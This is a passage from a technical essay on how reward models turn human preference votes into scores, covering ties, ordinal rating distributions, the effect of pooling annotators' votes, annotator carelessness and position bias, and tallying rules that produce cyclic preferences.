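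That conversion makes sense if a strong preference from one annotator predicts that others will agree. A direct test would take pairs judged by at least two annotators, sort them by how strongly the first preferred one response, and count how often the second chose the same one. The relationship may hold for some kinds of prompt and fail for others. For example, annotators would tend to agree that a response without a typo is slightly better, but they could have strong and opposing preferences about manners. The gain on RewardBench doesn't settle whether strong preferences predict agreement, because that benchmark contains little disagreement to predict.

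### Ties

Ties are another measure of closeness. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies the Rao-Kupper model, mentioned in the discussion of SimPO's margin, to DPO. In this model, α is the margin an annotator needs to name a winner. With α = 0.5, equal responses tie 24% of the time, and responses two points apart tie 11% of the time.

For a tie, their loss equals a constant plus

log(1 + exp(z + α)) + log(1 + exp(−z + α)).

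Each term is the logistic loss for a win with a margin of α, so a tie has the same effect as one such win for each response. The gradient is zero when the scores are equal, and otherwise gradient descent moves them closer together.

The model also allows a test of the link that doesn't need a third response. As shares of all judgements, including ties, the first and second responses' wins have log-odds of z − α and −z − α. These sum to −2α, whatever the value of z. If annotators judge many pairs repeatedly and may declare ties, this sum should be the same for every pair under the logistic link. Under the probit link, the sum of the shares' normal quantiles should be constant instead. The test assumes that people need the same margin to name a winner on every pair.

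Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which up to 30% were ties. Their method ordered held-out pairs better than DPO did. It also improved on DPO when the data had no ties, where the two differ only in the margin α, so ties can't explain all of the improvement.

These results provide little evidence about human judgement, because the ties are pairs that GPT-4 gave equal quality scores. They do show that forcing a choice can turn a tie into a recorded preference. In one UltraFeedback pair, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset records one as preferred and the other as rejected.

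### A distribution in place of a score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces each response's single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from the second's. If half of annotators love a response and half dislike it, its distribution can have two peaks.

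A model that gives each response a distribution of ratings can fit cyclic preferences, which no increasing function of score differences can reproduce. Suppose response A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations.

Drawing the two ratings independently causes a different problem, because it ignores that the people who like one response may be the ones who dislike the other. Suppose half of annotators rate the apology 9 and the blunt reply 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each response has an equal chance of drawing a 9 or a 1, so the model predicts a tie half the time, even though no annotator is indifferent.

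Plain votes also don't show why a distribution is wide. An 80% share could come from a fixed rating of 5 for the winner and an uncertain rating for the loser, or the reverse. The paper's gradient analysis shows that training on a vote pushes the winner's probability towards the highest rating and the loser's towards the lowest. With one vote per pair, training can therefore produce the same runaway behaviour as the logistic loss, but only up to the ends of the rating scale.

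The paper addresses this by adding labels of good, normal or bad, which confine each response's rating to part of the scale. The labels improved accuracy on PPE-P by 0.2 to 1.2 points at four model sizes, and lowered it on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The ordinal models had the best averages over four benchmarks, but their best result on PPE-P was 65.3%, compared with 68.3% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. Modelling disagreement therefore hasn't yet led to better predictions of human votes on this benchmark, though the comparison doesn't show that a single score is better, because the base models and training data differed.

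### What pooling does to the curve

Even if every annotator follows the logistic link exactly, the pooled votes generally don't, because the pooled share averages the annotators' choice probabilities rather than their score differences. Suppose the score difference z is 3 for half of the annotators and −1 for the other half. Their probabilities of choosing the first response are 95% and 27%, so the pooled share is 61%. Under a single logistic link, that share corresponds to z = 0.45, less than half the true average of 1.

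In each row of the next table, the average score difference is 1.

| Annotators' score differences | Share choosing the first response | z from a single logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 80% at 2, 20% at −3 | 71% | 0.92 |
| Half at 3, half at −1 | 61% | 0.45 |
| Half at 5, half at −3 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 20% at 9, 80% at −1 | 42% | −0.34 |

The vote share ranges from 42% to 73% while the average score difference stays the same, so no link function can convert that average into the share. In the last row even the direction is wrong, because the logistic curve flattens, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

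Pooling does less harm if disagreement is equally large on every pair. Suppose annotators follow the probit link and their score differences are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The pooled share is then Φ(μ/√(1 + τ²)), which is the probit link with a different scale. With τ = 2, every pooled z is 2.24 times too small, which a developer can correct by changing β. But people disagree far more about tone than about arithmetic, so τ probably varies widely between prompts.

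The linear link is an exception. If each annotator chooses the first response with probability 1/2 + z/2, the pooled share is 1/2 plus half the average z, and the squared loss recovers that average exactly. For example, annotators with z values of 0.6 and −0.2 choose the first response 80% and 40% of the time, so the pooled share is 60% and the recovered z is 0.2. The squared loss has this advantage on pooled data only if individuals follow the linear link, which can't describe anyone whose score difference is outside the range −1 to 1.

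### Differences in care, position and taste

Annotators can also agree about quality and differ only in how carefully they judge. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model this in two ways in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. In the first, an annotator sometimes votes at random, which gives the lapse-rate link. In the second, each annotator has a commitment level θ between 0 and 1 and chooses the better response with probability F(θd), where F is the logistic function and d is the true score difference.

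Suppose half of annotators are careful (θ = 1) and half are careless (θ = 0.2). The better item in a pair then wins 64% of the pooled votes when the difference is 1 and 86% when it is 5. Under a logistic link, these shares imply differences of 0.58 and 1.83, a ratio of 3.2 instead of 5. Unlike differences in taste, this mixture still produces one curve for all pairs, provided each pair gets the same mixture. The methods for an unknown link could recover that curve.

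Very easy pairs can distinguish the two versions. An annotator who votes at random 20% of the time gets 10% of them wrong, however easy they are. An annotator with θ = 0.44 also gets 10% wrong at a difference of 5, but only about 1% at a difference of 10. Liu and colleagues recommend checking annotators with questions that have highly certain answers and the same format as the ordinary questions. In their experiments on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer.

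Some annotators favour a position on the screen. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, describe people who click one side when they are tired or a pair is confusing, and others who always click the same side to finish quickly. They model this by adding a constant to an annotator's score differences. With a constant of 0.5, the favoured side of an evenly matched pair wins 62% of the time, but at z = 4 the constant raises the win rate by less than a percentage point. Bower's account of hesitation leads to the same formula. If a chooser looks at the left option 60% of the time, the log-odds of choosing it rise by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Random ordering cancels the average effect on close pairs but leaves the votes noisier.

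Differences in taste require a separate adjustment for each person or group. Xu and colleagues start from a common ranking and let individuals depart from it only where the votes strongly support it. They also applied a group version of the method to film ratings from the website MovieLens, with raters grouped into 21 occupations. Farmers, tradesmen and artists departed furthest from the common preference, and homemakers, writers and the self-employed were close to it.

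One study tested three versions of a model that allows for differences between annotators, using a squared loss, a Bradley-Terry link and a Thurstone link, on simulated data and three crowdsourced datasets. Allowing for these differences improved predictions over methods that fit one ranking for everyone. The study also reports that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone versions were more precise than the squared-loss version on binary votes. Choosing a link and modelling the annotators are therefore separate improvements, and a developer who records who cast each vote can make both.

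### Rules that no fixed link describes

A single consistent person can also produce votes that no link fits. Cousins and colleagues draw on interviews in which people described simple rules for deciding who should receive a donated kidney. Some considered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and chose the patient with more, a rule called tallying.

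These two habits have different consequences for a preference loss. Treating the number of dependents as none or any changes the score, which becomes a step instead of a slope, and a flexible reward model can learn that with any link. Tallying changes how people combine the features, and it can produce cycles. Take three responses rated from 1 to 3:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
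| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Response A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A person who picks whichever response wins on more criteria will always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so more votes or more careful annotators won't remove the cycle.

Tallying also violates an axiom proposed by Cousins and colleagues, which requires the probability of choosing A over C to depend only on the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. With different ratings from those in the example above, a person who tallies might still choose A over B and B over C, but choose A over C instead of C over A. Cousins and colleagues present their axioms partly as a description of good decisions and partly of actual ones, and say that breaking an axiom needn't be a serious failure of reasoning. To predict votes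 made by tallying, a reward model would have to score pairs instead of single responses.
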